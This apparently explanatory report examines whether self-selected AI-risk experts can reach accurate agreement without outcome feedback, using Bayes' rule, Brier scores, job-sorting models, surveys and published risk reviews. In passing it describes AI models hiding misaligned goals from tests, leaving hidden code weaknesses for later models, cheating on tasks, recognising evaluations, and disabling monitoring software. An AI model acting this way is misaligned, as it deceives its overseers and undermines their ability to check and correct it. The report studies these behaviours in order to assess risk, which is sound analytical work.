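# Can self-selected experts without outside feedback converge on accurate beliefs about AI risk?

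## What the question asks

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish assessments of how likely a new system is to cause a catastrophe. Outside evaluators, who test AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour, review some of these assessments. Many of the people who do this work chose it partly because of what they already believed about AI, and they rarely find out whether their estimates were right. The question is whether such people can come to agree about the danger, and whether their agreement would be evidence that they were right.

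In early 2026, for example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued that its new model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, which it defined as actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, reached the same conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

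Suppose an evaluator signs a judgement like this one, the developer releases the model, and after a year of ordinary use nobody can point to a catastrophe it caused. The evaluator has learned that disaster was not close to certain, but she still can't tell whether the risk was one in twenty or one in ten thousand, because a quiet year was likely in either case.

She also hasn't learned whether her reasons were good. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but was uncertain about one of the main claims supporting it, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals (goals its developer did not intend) from Anthropic's tests. The year would be quiet if the model had no such goals, but it might also be quiet if the model had them and never found a good opportunity to act on them. Some of the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered would also take longer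 than a year to cause harm. For example, a model might leave a hidden weakness in code that only a later model would exploit.

### Outcomes and substitutes for outcomes

Outcome feedback means learning how the thing one estimated turned out. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain for Tuesday gets this feedback on Tuesday. The evaluator also gets a little, by learning whether the catastrophe happened during the year, but one year without a catastrophe provides very little information about a small probability.

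People who lack outcome feedback often turn to a proxy outcome, a result they can check soon and treat as evidence about one they cannot check. Test results are the usual example. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on safety tests, gives the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. For Gemini 4 Neon, a Google DeepMind model from November 2026, the share was 8.0%. A person could have forecast that number and learned within weeks whether the forecast was accurate.

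Two people can accept the same test result and disagree about what it implies for the risk of catastrophe. METR found 19 cheating runs by Opus 4.6 while measuring its abilities, against five by the model before it, though the software differed and the detection methods were not identical. METR took this cheating as weak evidence that some misaligned goals were present, but still agreed that the catastrophic risk was very low. It also worried that models can recognise when they are being tested, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

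The experts are trying to estimate deployment risk, the probability that releasing or running an AI system leads to a stated serious harm. The definition includes running a system because developers use their own models internally, sometimes before any release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

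"Stated" also matters, because a good deal of apparent disagreement about AI risk disappears once both parties name the system, the harm and the period. This report is concerned with the disagreement that remains. For example, the estimate in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* came from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) gives its period as the next decade. Hubinger's figure does not contradict his employer's "very low" for Opus 4.6, because he was estimating the risk from AI in general over ten years rather than from one model.

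### Self-selection and protected roles

Here, an optimist is someone whose estimate of AI risk is low relative to other informed people, and a pessimist is someone whose estimate is high. Neither word implies that the person is wrong. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they clustered into two groups, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent.

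A survey of this kind records what people believe but not whether they believed it before they took their jobs. Self-selection means people enter, stay in or leave a job partly because of what they already believe. Someone who expects AI to go badly has a reason to take up safety research, or to quit a company that builds AI, as a colleague of Hubinger's did shortly before news outlets reported his estimate. When this sorting is strong, a survey of one workplace partly measures who applied to work there. But the sorting is far from complete. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction and review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk.

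Self-selection would do less damage if jobs corrected the people in them. A trader who keeps misjudging prices runs out of money. A protected role is a post whose holder keeps it whether or not his risk estimates turn out right, and such posts exist among optimists and pessimists alike:

- A tenured academic keeps her chair whether she has called the danger negligible or grave.
- A grant-funded safety researcher needs his funder to renew the grant. The funder can judge his papers and his plans, but has no way to check his probability of catastrophe.
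- A developer's in-house risk assessor writes the estimate on which a release partly depends. If nothing happens afterwards, an estimate of 0.1% and an estimate of 5% look equally respectable.
- An executive answers to a board for revenue, products and reputation. A disaster might cost him his job, but an estimate that was ten times too low would usually cost him nothing, because usually no disaster would follow.

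The protection covers only one kind of failure. All four can lose their posts for other reasons, and all may care a great deal about being right. Outside evaluators face pressures of their own. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review of the Opus 4.6 assessment and of a later review of a different assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). By METR's account, that power changed no major conclusion in either case. But the people who hold vetoes, renew grants or sit on boards do not know the true risk either.

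### Agreement and accuracy

Convergence means that the gap between two people's or two groups' probabilities shrinks, which does not imply that either is right. Suppose the correct estimate for some release is 1%, meaning that about ten of 1,000 releases just like it would end in the stated harm. Two assessors can then be in any of four positions.

| | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
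| They agree and are right | 1% | 1% |
| They agree and are wrong | 20% | 20% |
| They disagree and one is right | 1% | 20% |
| They disagree and both are wrong | 0.01% | 20% |

An onlooker who never sees outcomes can tell the first two rows from the last two by asking the assessors for their numbers, but he cannot tell the first row from the second. Compromise does not help him. If the pair in the third row split the difference at 10.5%, they would agree, but the one who had been right would now be wrong.

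A similar problem came up in the Opus 4.6 assessment. Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. Three thought it likely and two thought it already possible. After follow-up questions, all five changed their answers, and the company reported that none of the 16 believed it. METR pointed out that the follow-up might have put pressure on those five, though it could not say how much. They may have misread the question at first, or they may have given in to pressure. The final count is zero of 16 either way, so the count alone is poor evidence about which happened.

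### Probability, odds and Bayes' rule

Odds and log-odds make it possible to calculate exactly how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Using natural logarithms, they are about −2.2 for 10% and −4.6 for 1%.

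The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a very simple form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain model will cause a stated catastrophe within a year, and an optimist thinks there is a 1% chance. In a test, the model switches off the software that monitors it. Both think that a model that will cause the catastrophe would do this 60% of the time and any other model 20% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The pessimist's odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. The optimist's odds rise from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of just under 3%.

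Both have reasoned correctly and they agree completely about what the test meant, yet the gap between them has grown from 9 percentage points to 22. In log-odds, each has moved up by 1.1, so the distance between them is unchanged. A single shared observation therefore need not bring people's beliefs closer together. Many observations can, under conditions set out in convergence theorems, and one of those conditions concerns whether the two parties interpret the evidence in the same way.

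### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared stated probabilities with how often it rained for 85 forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. When the forecast was 80% or more, it rained only about half the time. A forecaster who sees this result knows to make her high forecasts less extreme.

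Calibration alone is a low bar, because someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days can say 30% every day and be perfectly calibrated. The Brier score also rewards telling rainy days from dry ones. In its usual modern form, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Brier's original version runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern score for a yes-or-no event. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on the same scale.

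If the year passes without a catastrophe, the pessimist, who said 10%, gets a modern score of 0.1 squared, or 0.01. The optimist, who said 1%, gets 0.01 squared, or 0.0001. The optimist wins by less than a hundredth of a point, and someone who had said 0% would have beaten them both with a perfect score of 0. The win is weak evidence that the optimist's estimate was better, because even if 10% were exactly right, there would be no catastrophe nine times in ten, and the optimist would come out ahead each time.

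By Bayes' rule, a year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Such a year has a probability of 90% if the true annual risk is 10%, and 99% if it is 1%, so the likelihood ratio is 10 to 11. An onlooker who began with even odds between the two estimates should move from 50% to about 48% for the higher one. To reach odds of 20 to 1 against it, he would need 32 quiet years in a row, whereas one catastrophe would shift the odds tenfold towards it. Separating 1% from 0.01% with the same 20 to 1 confidence would take about 300 quiet years.

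Those calculations overstate the strength of the evidence, because they treat every year and every model as a repeat of the same experiment, when developers keep changing the models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies partly on experience with the company's earlier models, but lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. METR had already objected to a similar step in the Opus 4.6 assessment, arguing that the changes since the previous model were plausibly large enough that the earlier model's good behaviour offered no strong assurance about the new one. Optimists and pessimists can also differ on how far a clean record carries over from one model to the next.

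A more basic obstacle is that forecasts made in words rather than numbers can't be scored for accuracy. Calling a risk "very low" and warning that AI "could" be catastrophic are both compatible with any outcome, so neither claim can be given a Brier score.

### Frequent harms and rare catastrophes

This applies less to harms that happen often. If one forecaster expects criminals to use 1% of a service's 10,000 accounts for fraud next month and another expects 10%, the first is predicting 100 cases and the second 1,000. One month's count would show which forecast was closer, if somebody recorded the cases. According to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a third-party summary of a report that the UK government commissioned, systematic data on how common and severe AI-enabled scams, fraud and blackmail are remain limited, although individual cases are well established.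 Better record-keeping could fix this.

It could not do the same for catastrophes. Sarma and colleagues describe the problem for forecasts of artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. No such forecast has ever resolved, and the relevant events are too rare to give regular feedback on calibration. Skill at short-term questions with clear answers may not carry over to long-term, vague ones. They are discussing when such AI will arrive, not how much harm a given release will do, but the same reasoning applies to deployment risk. It applies more strongly in one respect, because if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to score the forecast, so an estimate like Hubinger's can only be scored if the event doesn't happen.

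An optimist and a pessimist may therefore work for decades in different jobs, each seeing plenty of evidence about fraud, cheating and test scores but almost none about the event they most disagree on. The first part of the question is whether anything, such as argument, proxy outcomes or the shock of a serious incident, brings their probabilities closer together under these conditions. The second is whether it also moves them towards the truth, or would have produced the same agreement had the truth been different.

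## How optimists and pessimists end up in different jobs

Beliefs can sort people into jobs at three points: when they decide where to apply, when employers and funders choose among them, and when staff decide whether to stay. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider described this cycle in 1987 as attraction, selection and attrition. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) summarises his account, in which organisations attract people like those already there, choose applicants who resemble their staff and lose the people who fit badly, so their members become more alike over time.

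### Applying, hiring and leaving

When an organisation's founders think AI could kill everyone and advertise for researchers to help prevent it, someone who finds the idea silly probably won't apply. If she does, she will struggle to explain at interview why the work matters, and the founders will prefer an applicant who can. If she gets the job anyway, she will spend her days on a problem she considers imaginary, and she will probably leave sooner than her colleagues. A foundation that thinks the danger is grave sorts people in much the same way when it chooses among grant proposals. This sorting can happen without anyone being dishonest or finding out whether AI is dangerous.

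The evidence for the cycle is weaker than it may seem. *Do People Make the Place?* describes an experiment in which subjects received job offers from two organisations and accepted one. If people prefer organisations whose members resemble them, the subjects who chose one organisation should have differed from those who chose the other. They differed in their need for achievement, but in none of the other psychological needs measured. Sorting by belief may well be stronger, because a belief that AI is dangerous bears much more directly on a safety job than a general need does on an ordinary one, but this experiment did not test it.

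*On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (Van den Steen, 2010) models how people sort into firms by belief. It assumes that people openly disagree about which course of action will succeed, and that each of them cares how decisions turn out. A manager who is sure that one method is right expects better decisions from applicants who agree with her, so she screens for agreement. Applicants prefer managers who agree with them for the same reason. Once hired, staff learn together from experience that the manager directs, which brings their beliefs even closer. The resulting shared view is often unintended and can outlast the people who first held it.

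Van den Steen also found that shared beliefs should be strongest among the most important employees, and in older and more successful firms whose managers hold strong beliefs. Since success may produce agreement, agreement within a successful AI company is poor evidence that its shared view caused its success. It is even weaker evidence that the company is right about catastrophe, because its success so far has hardly tested that view.

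Sorting does not always make people alike. Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argued that public offices can attract the people their employer most wants and the people it least wants, with few in between. In the 2004 working paper of the same title, an official decides whether a client should receive some benefit, and she chooses whether to work hard at getting the decision right. Her employer can't see how hard she works or tell beforehand how much she cares about clients. It can only pay a wage, check some decisions and dismiss people. Applicants care what happens to clients even if somebody else takes the job.

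Suppose clients do better when officials are careful. People who care a lot about clients apply, because they would do the work better than whoever would otherwise hold the post. People who are hostile to clients also apply, because they can leave clients worse off by being careless. People in the middle don't apply at a modest wage, because they gain too little from the work itself. If the wage is high enough, everyone applies, and the staff become a random sample of the available workers.

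Prendergast's model is about preferences, so applying it to beliefs about AI is an analogy. But an evaluator's job has similar features, because her effort is hard to observe and she would care about the result even if someone else held the job. The job might attract both people who think AI companies are risking lives and want to stop releases, and people who think exaggerated fears are delaying a valuable technology and want to speed releases up. A person with no strong view might prefer a better-paid job elsewhere.

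Prendergast also showed that an employer may have good reason to hire biased staff. Tax cheats benefit from careless inspectors, so an inspector with little sympathy for taxpayers will investigate harder. Similarly, a regulator might prefer evaluators who distrust developers. Their distrust would make them search harder for faults, but it would probably also raise their estimates of the risk, so the person best suited to look for dangerous faults may not be the best judge of how likely a catastrophe is.

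### What a threshold does to honest estimates

People who are unbiased as a group can still produce badly biased opinions once they sort themselves into jobs. Suppose the true risk of a given catastrophe is 1%, and 1,000 qualified people each estimate it. Their estimates, in log-odds, are normally distributed around the truth with a standard deviation of 1.5. About two thirds of them will give a figure between 0.2% and 4.3%, and the median will be the correct 1%.

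Now suppose that only people who put the risk at 10% or more take safety jobs. In log-odds, 10% is −2.2 and the true risk is −4.6, so the threshold is 2.4, or 1.6 standard deviations, above the truth. About 5.5% of a normal distribution lies above that threshold, so 55 people enter. Their average log-odds are about −1.56, a probability of about 17%. That is 17 times the true risk, even though all 55 are sincere and nobody has paid them to exaggerate.

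Self-selection can also produce a group that underestimates the risk. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and only people whose estimates are below 1% take jobs developing AI. Again about 55 of the 1,000 enter, and their average log-odds are about −5.23, which corresponds to a risk of roughly 0.5%. The true risk is nearly 20 times higher.

The table applies both rules at once for three possible values of the true risk. People whose estimates lie between 1% and 10% take neither kind of job. The averages are calculated in log-odds and converted back to probabilities.

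| True risk | Share in safety jobs | Their average estimate | Share in development jobs | Their average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 14% | 94% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 17% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 50% | 27% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

A hundredfold increase in the true risk raises the safety workers' average only from 14% to 27%. Someone who surveyed both groups would find safety workers far more worried than developers in every row, and could easily mistake one row for another. The number of people in each job changes much more with the true risk. But in practice, headcounts also depend on vacancies, salaries and grants, so the safety field may be small because it is poorly funded.

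After this kind of sorting, a single opinion is weak evidence about the risk. Suppose an onlooker wants to know whether the risk is 10% or 1%. If he picks one of the 1,000 people at random and she says 17%, her answer is about seven times as probable if the risk is 10% as if it is 1%, which makes it useful evidence. If he asks a safety worker and she says 17%, that likelihood ratio is about 0.8. Her answer is almost no evidence, because he already knew she would say at least 10%. A developer's answer of 0.5% is weak evidence for the same reason. Sorting doesn't weaken a test result or an argument that he can check for himself, whoever gives it to him.

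The best correction would be to survey people before they choose their jobs, for example in graduate school, and follow them afterwards. A researcher who can reach only safety workers could instead estimate the true risk from their average answer, if he knew the threshold and the spread of opinion in the original pool. But that method is very sensitive to survey error. According to the table, an average of 17% implies a true risk of 1%, while an average of 14% implies 0.1%, and a survey could easily be wrong by three percentage points.

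Real sorting is also less strict than this, because people choose jobs for the salary, the city and the colleagues as well. If these reasons vary as much from person to person as the estimates do, and count equally in the choice, the same 5.5% of people would average about 8% instead of 17%. A more serious problem is the assumption that errors in the original pool cancel out. If most AI researchers have read the same alarming book, or trained in a field that has never had a fatal accident, their errors will tend to run in the same direction, and even a survey of every researcher would reproduce the error.

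### Whether specialists are pessimists by selection

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, used a selection argument to decide whose forecasts to trust in judging whether faster science is worth the added danger of engineered pandemics. The forecasts came from a 2022 tournament of specialists and superforecasters (people with a proven record on short-term questions). He calculated that the specialists' forecasts implied a yearly risk of extinction from engineered pandemics 143 times as high as the superforecasters' did.

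Clancy noticed that people who worried about one kind of catastrophe tended to worry about unrelated ones too. The third of participants most concerned about AI gave a 0.14% chance that an asteroid, supervolcano or other natural event would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least concerned third gave 0.01%. He took this as a sign that some people lean towards pessimism or optimism in general, and therefore that either the specialists were too pessimistic or the superforecasters too optimistic.

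Clancy thought the first more likely. Someone who is too pessimistic about catastrophes has a reason to study them and so become a specialist, but he saw no reason why people who are too optimistic about them would join forecasting tournaments and do well. Superforecasters also lose points when general optimism makes their forecasts wrong, while specialists may never have their pessimism corrected. Partly for these reasons, he thought there was about a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters were right.

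Clancy also looked for a case where specialists' pessimism could be compared with what happened. In a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chances of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, and apparently one took place. This fits his argument, but even if 2.75 was the correct expected number, there was about a 24% chance of one attack or none. He called the evidence scant.

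Superforecasters, however, are also a selected group. One who becomes convinced that AI is likely to be catastrophic may give up general forecasting to work on AI safety, leaving the remaining superforecasters more optimistic on average. People who underrate catastrophes might also do well in tournaments, for a reason Clancy did not see. Low probabilities for dramatic events usually score well on short-term questions, as the optimist's 1% did after a quiet year. The same habit may or may not work for questions about the rest of the century, and superforecasters cannot find out from the feedback they get.

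Developers are self-selected too. Anyone who dismisses safety researchers because worried people apply for safety jobs should also dismiss developers because unworried people apply for development jobs. The same argument would apply equally to specialists in nuclear war or climate change, so we can't use it alone to tell a false alarm from a justified one.

Another reply is that studying AI risk may cause concern. A student might begin with no opinion, read about how AI could go wrong, become worried and then apply for a safety job. Her worry would still have preceded her job, but it would rest on evidence that other people have not examined. The worked example left out this possibility because everyone's estimates in it were equally accurate. Clancy accepted that specialists may know of dangers that superforecasters have overlooked, but pointed out that the forecasts he used were made after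 the two groups had exchanged arguments. How much that exchange matters depends on how well they listened to each other.

Clancy's argument is a reason to discount the specialists' figures somewhat, but not to adopt the superforecasters' figures unchanged, because nobody has measured how strongly selection affects either group.

### Familiarity and concern among AI experts

Field's survey found two clusters of opinion among AI experts, and he favoured the view that unfamiliarity explains much of the scepticism. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Respondents rated how familiar they were with four AI safety concepts and four ordinary machine-learning concepts, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. One safety concept was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals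 would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on.

People in the "controllable tool" cluster tended to believe that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. They knew more safety concepts and were more likely to be safety researchers. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

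That is a large gap, but it is based on very few people. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, so there were about ten at most, and their averages on all nine statements match what a group of seven would produce. Most of them came through the Cambridge AI safety fellowship where Field did the work, so they had already applied to a safety programme and been accepted.

People who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree less that the risks are overstated, but the link was modest. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. The link was clearer for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew the concept well or fairly well, 15% thought people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

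Learning the concepts may make people worried, or worried people may go and learn the concepts. It is especially hard to tell which, because the terms come from a literature written largely by people who were already concerned. A survey would probably find that people who know the vocabulary of astrology tend to believe in it, just as people who know the vocabulary of toxicology tend to worry about lead pipes. Only the second group has learned about a real danger, so the correlation doesn't show whether a worry is justified.

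One part of Field's survey could in principle separate cause from effect. He randomly assigned people one of four short readings: three warnings about technology and a *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk. He then asked about the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and reactions to all four readings were similar. Field suggested that people might be defending settled worldviews. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per reading, and each had read for less than five minutes. The experiment is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of months of study, and no evidence about what people believed before they chose their careers.

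A better test would place similar people in different jobs for reasons unrelated to their beliefs, then ask about their beliefs later. Klein (2007), in *Formation of Beliefs About Markets*, illustrated the problem with sociologists, who may lean left because studying sociology changed their views or because people on the left choose the field. He pointed to a study by Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky of squatters in Argentina, some of whom gained legal title to their land while very similar neighbours did not. Those who gained titles came to hold more pro-market beliefs, so circumstances can change beliefs without self-selection. An oversubscribed AI safety fellowship might allow a similar test if it chose among qualified applicants by lottery, but this would measure only the fellowship's effect on people who had applied.

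### Who leaves AI companies, and who stays

A survey comparing safety staff with other staff at the same company would reveal more about sorting than Field's could. No company or outside researcher seems to have published one in 2025 or 2026. The remaining evidence is mostly public statements by current and recently departed employees.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over 'out of control' AI fears*, he had previously quit OpenAI. At both companies he had worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, which gives a model most of its general abilities. His resignation fits Schneider's account, which predicts that pessimists will leave development jobs.

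Departures like this can change the average opinion in a workplace even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a development team has 90 people who put the risk at 1% and ten who put it at 10%. The ten leave for a safety group whose ten members all say 30%. The development team's average falls from 1.9% to 1%, and the safety group's average falls from 30% to 20%. A second survey after the move would show that both groups had become more optimistic on average.

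However, Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic apparently shared his fear, so he was not a misfit there in the ordinary sense. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, publicly replied that Coxon was right about this and gave his own estimate of more than 10%. Hubinger still works there. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he thinks Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for systems far more capable than people.

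So two people with similar beliefs about the danger made opposite decisions about their jobs. Coxon's description of Anthropic suggests why. He says in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* that people there understand the stakes but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. Prendergast's applicants make the same comparison when they ask who would do the work if they didn't. Believing that AI is dangerous can therefore lead someone to join a company that builds it, to leave one, or to join and later leave, so a person's job is an unreliable guide to how dangerous they think AI is.

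Coxon also thought the two companies differed, and said that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake. This is one man's impression of two large workplaces, but some sorting between them would be unsurprising, since former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, wrote that the more senior people are, the more worried they are. That fits Van den Steen's prediction that shared beliefs are strongest among important employees, but senior staff could also be more worried because they know more.

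Publicised resignations can't show which way people are moving overall. A researcher who quits a company because she fears extinction makes international news, but one who leaves AI safety because she has decided the danger is exaggerated probably doesn't. Counting news stories would therefore overstate how often concern drives people out.

### Pay, status and funding

A biased opinion can come from selection, which determines who holds a job, or from incentives, which affect what the holder says afterwards and perhaps what she comes to believe.

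Coxon's case shows how hard it is to remove all incentives. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, he left Anthropic after four months, although staff must stay six to keep their shares, and said he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* adds that he still owns shares in OpenAI, and that most earlier critics who left large AI companies had cashed out their stock first. Giving up money is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right. Mint also reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors.

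People who build AI have financial reasons to describe the risk as low, since alarm could bring regulation and reduce the value of their shares. Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Critics sometimes suspect companies of exaggerating the risk, because talk of extinction advertises how powerful the product is. Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. If both pressures exist, a company's public statements could overstate or understate the risk.

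Safety researchers have incentives too, because their grants, jobs and much of their standing depend on other people taking the danger seriously. Many of them could earn more by building AI, so money is a poor explanation of why they entered the field. But money might still discourage someone who has done safety work for ten years from saying publicly that the problem was never serious.

Pay also affects selection. In Prendergast's model, higher wages attract people who care less about the work, which can lower average effort. Higher pay would also weaken sorting by belief. If evaluators earned as much as developers, more people without strong views on AI risk would apply, and evaluators' opinions would probably move closer to those of AI researchers in general. High salaries at AI companies should also attract some people who worry about the technology.

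The two kinds of bias need different remedies. An anonymous survey would let an executive admit to a high estimate, or a safety researcher to a low one, without risking a job or a grant. It would not correct for selection bias, because the respondents would still be people who had applied, been hired and stayed.

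## What two opposed camps need in order to converge

Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and an optimist thinks there is a 1% chance. The pessimist's odds are 1 to 4 and the optimist's are 1 to 99, so the pessimist's are about 25 times as high. Economists and statisticians have proved several theorems that give conditions under which two such people must end up agreeing. The dispute over AI risk meets some of these conditions much better than others.

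### What shared evidence does to the gap

If the two agree about what an observation means, then by Bayes' rule they should multiply their odds of catastrophe by the same likelihood ratio, which leaves hers about 25 times as high as his. Suppose both see a result that is 20 times more likely if AI won't cause a catastrophe than if it will. Her odds fall from 1:4 to 1:80, or 1.2%, and his fall from 1:99 to 1:1,980, or 0.05%. The table also shows the effect of evidence that points the other way.

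| Shared evidence | Pessimist | Optimist | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| 20 times likelier if AI is safe | 1.2% | 0.05% | 1.2 |
| 20 times likelier if AI is dangerous | 83.3% | 16.8% | 66.5 |
| 400 times likelier if AI is dangerous | 99% | 80% | 19 |

Reassuring evidence quickly brings the two camps' probabilities together. Alarming evidence first drives them apart, and it has to be about 400 times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one before the gap shrinks back to its original size. To reach 90%, the pessimist needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 36, while the optimist needs a ratio of 891.

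Whether 1.2% and 0.05% count as agreement depends on how the numbers are used. Both people would now tell a journalist that catastrophe is unlikely. But a government that spent on prevention in proportion to the risk would still spend about 24 times as much if it used her estimate instead of his.

### Quiet years and quiet deployments

The evidence everyone shares is that no catastrophe has happened yet. About 75 years of the century remain. If the danger is the same every year, the pessimist's 20% risk over that period works out at about 0.30% a year, and the optimist's 1% risk at about 0.013%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 97.1% on the pessimist's view and 99.9% on the optimist's, so a quiet decade shifts the odds between the two views by only about 3%. Someone who started out giving the pessimist's view a 50% chance of being right would now give it 49.3%.

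Even if the whole century passed without a catastrophe, he would only get down to about 45%, because the pessimist had given that outcome an 80% chance.

Both estimates would fall during the quiet decade for a different reason: less of the century would be left. With 65 years to go, her estimate would be 17.6% and his would be 0.87%, although neither had changed their mind about the yearly danger. Someone comparing two surveys taken ten years apart could easily mistake the drop for learning.

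The danger may well change over time. If the pessimist expects most of it after 2050, a quiet decade now is even weaker evidence against her. If she had given a 90% chance of catastrophe within ten years, a quiet decade would count against her by about ten to one. Waiting is therefore a very poor way to test a 20% risk spread over a lifetime, though it works well for bold short-term forecasts.

Counting deployments instead of years looks more promising. Suppose the two camps disagreed about whether each deployment of a new model carries a 10% or a 1% risk of catastrophe. Each deployment without a catastrophe would favour the lower estimate by 1.1 to 1, as each such year did when those were the annual risks, so it would again take 32 independent ones to reach 20 to 1. AI companies can make that many deployments in a few years.

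Hardly anyone believes that each deployment carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, because 32 deployments would then carry a 97% risk. If developers deploy 1,000 models this century, a pessimist who puts the total risk at 20% is assuming about 0.022% per deployment, and an optimist who puts it at 1% is assuming about 0.001%. Seeing 32 deployments without a catastrophe would then shift the odds between the two views by less than 1%.

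Real deployments are not independent either. A developer often trains successive models in similar ways, on overlapping data, and protects them with similar safeguards. If whether all 32 models are dangerous depends on a single possible flaw in the training method, then 32 quiet deployments are no stronger evidence than one, and the ratio is 1.1 instead of about 20. If the models fall into four unrelated families, the ratio is about 1.5.

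The deployments also differ from one another, because a new model may be able to do things that no earlier model could, including things that a catastrophe would require. Thirty-two uneventful deployments of models too weak to cause a catastrophe would be no evidence about the first model strong enough to cause one.

### Learning from each other's opinions

The optimist might also learn something from the pessimist's 20% estimate, since she may have read papers or seen test results that he hasn't. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage that Econlib quotes, call another person's opinion a "powerful summary" of everything that person knows.

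Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) turned this idea into a theorem with two conditions. First, the two people must have the same prior, meaning they would have given the same probabilities before either learned anything. Second, their current probabilities must be common knowledge, so that both know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on. Two people who tell each other their numbers and trust each other meet the second condition.

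In symbols, let p be the shared prior, A the catastrophe, and I₁ and I₂ what each person has learned:

if p(A | I₁) = a and p(A | I₂) = b are common knowledge, then a = b

The proof starts with the set C of all situations that their common knowledge leaves open. The pessimist's probability is a in every one of them, whatever she has learned, so the average over C, p(A | C), is also a. The same argument for the optimist gives p(A | C) = b, so a and b are equal.

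Aumann illustrated the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. One person has seen it land heads once and thinks the chance of heads on the next toss is 2/3. The other has seen it land tails once and thinks the chance is 1/3. When they exchange numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If they have seen several tosses and neither knows how many the other saw, one exchange may not be enough, because an estimate of 2/3 could come from one head in one toss or three heads in four. But if they keep revising their numbers and announcing them, the theorem implies that the numbers will eventually be equal.

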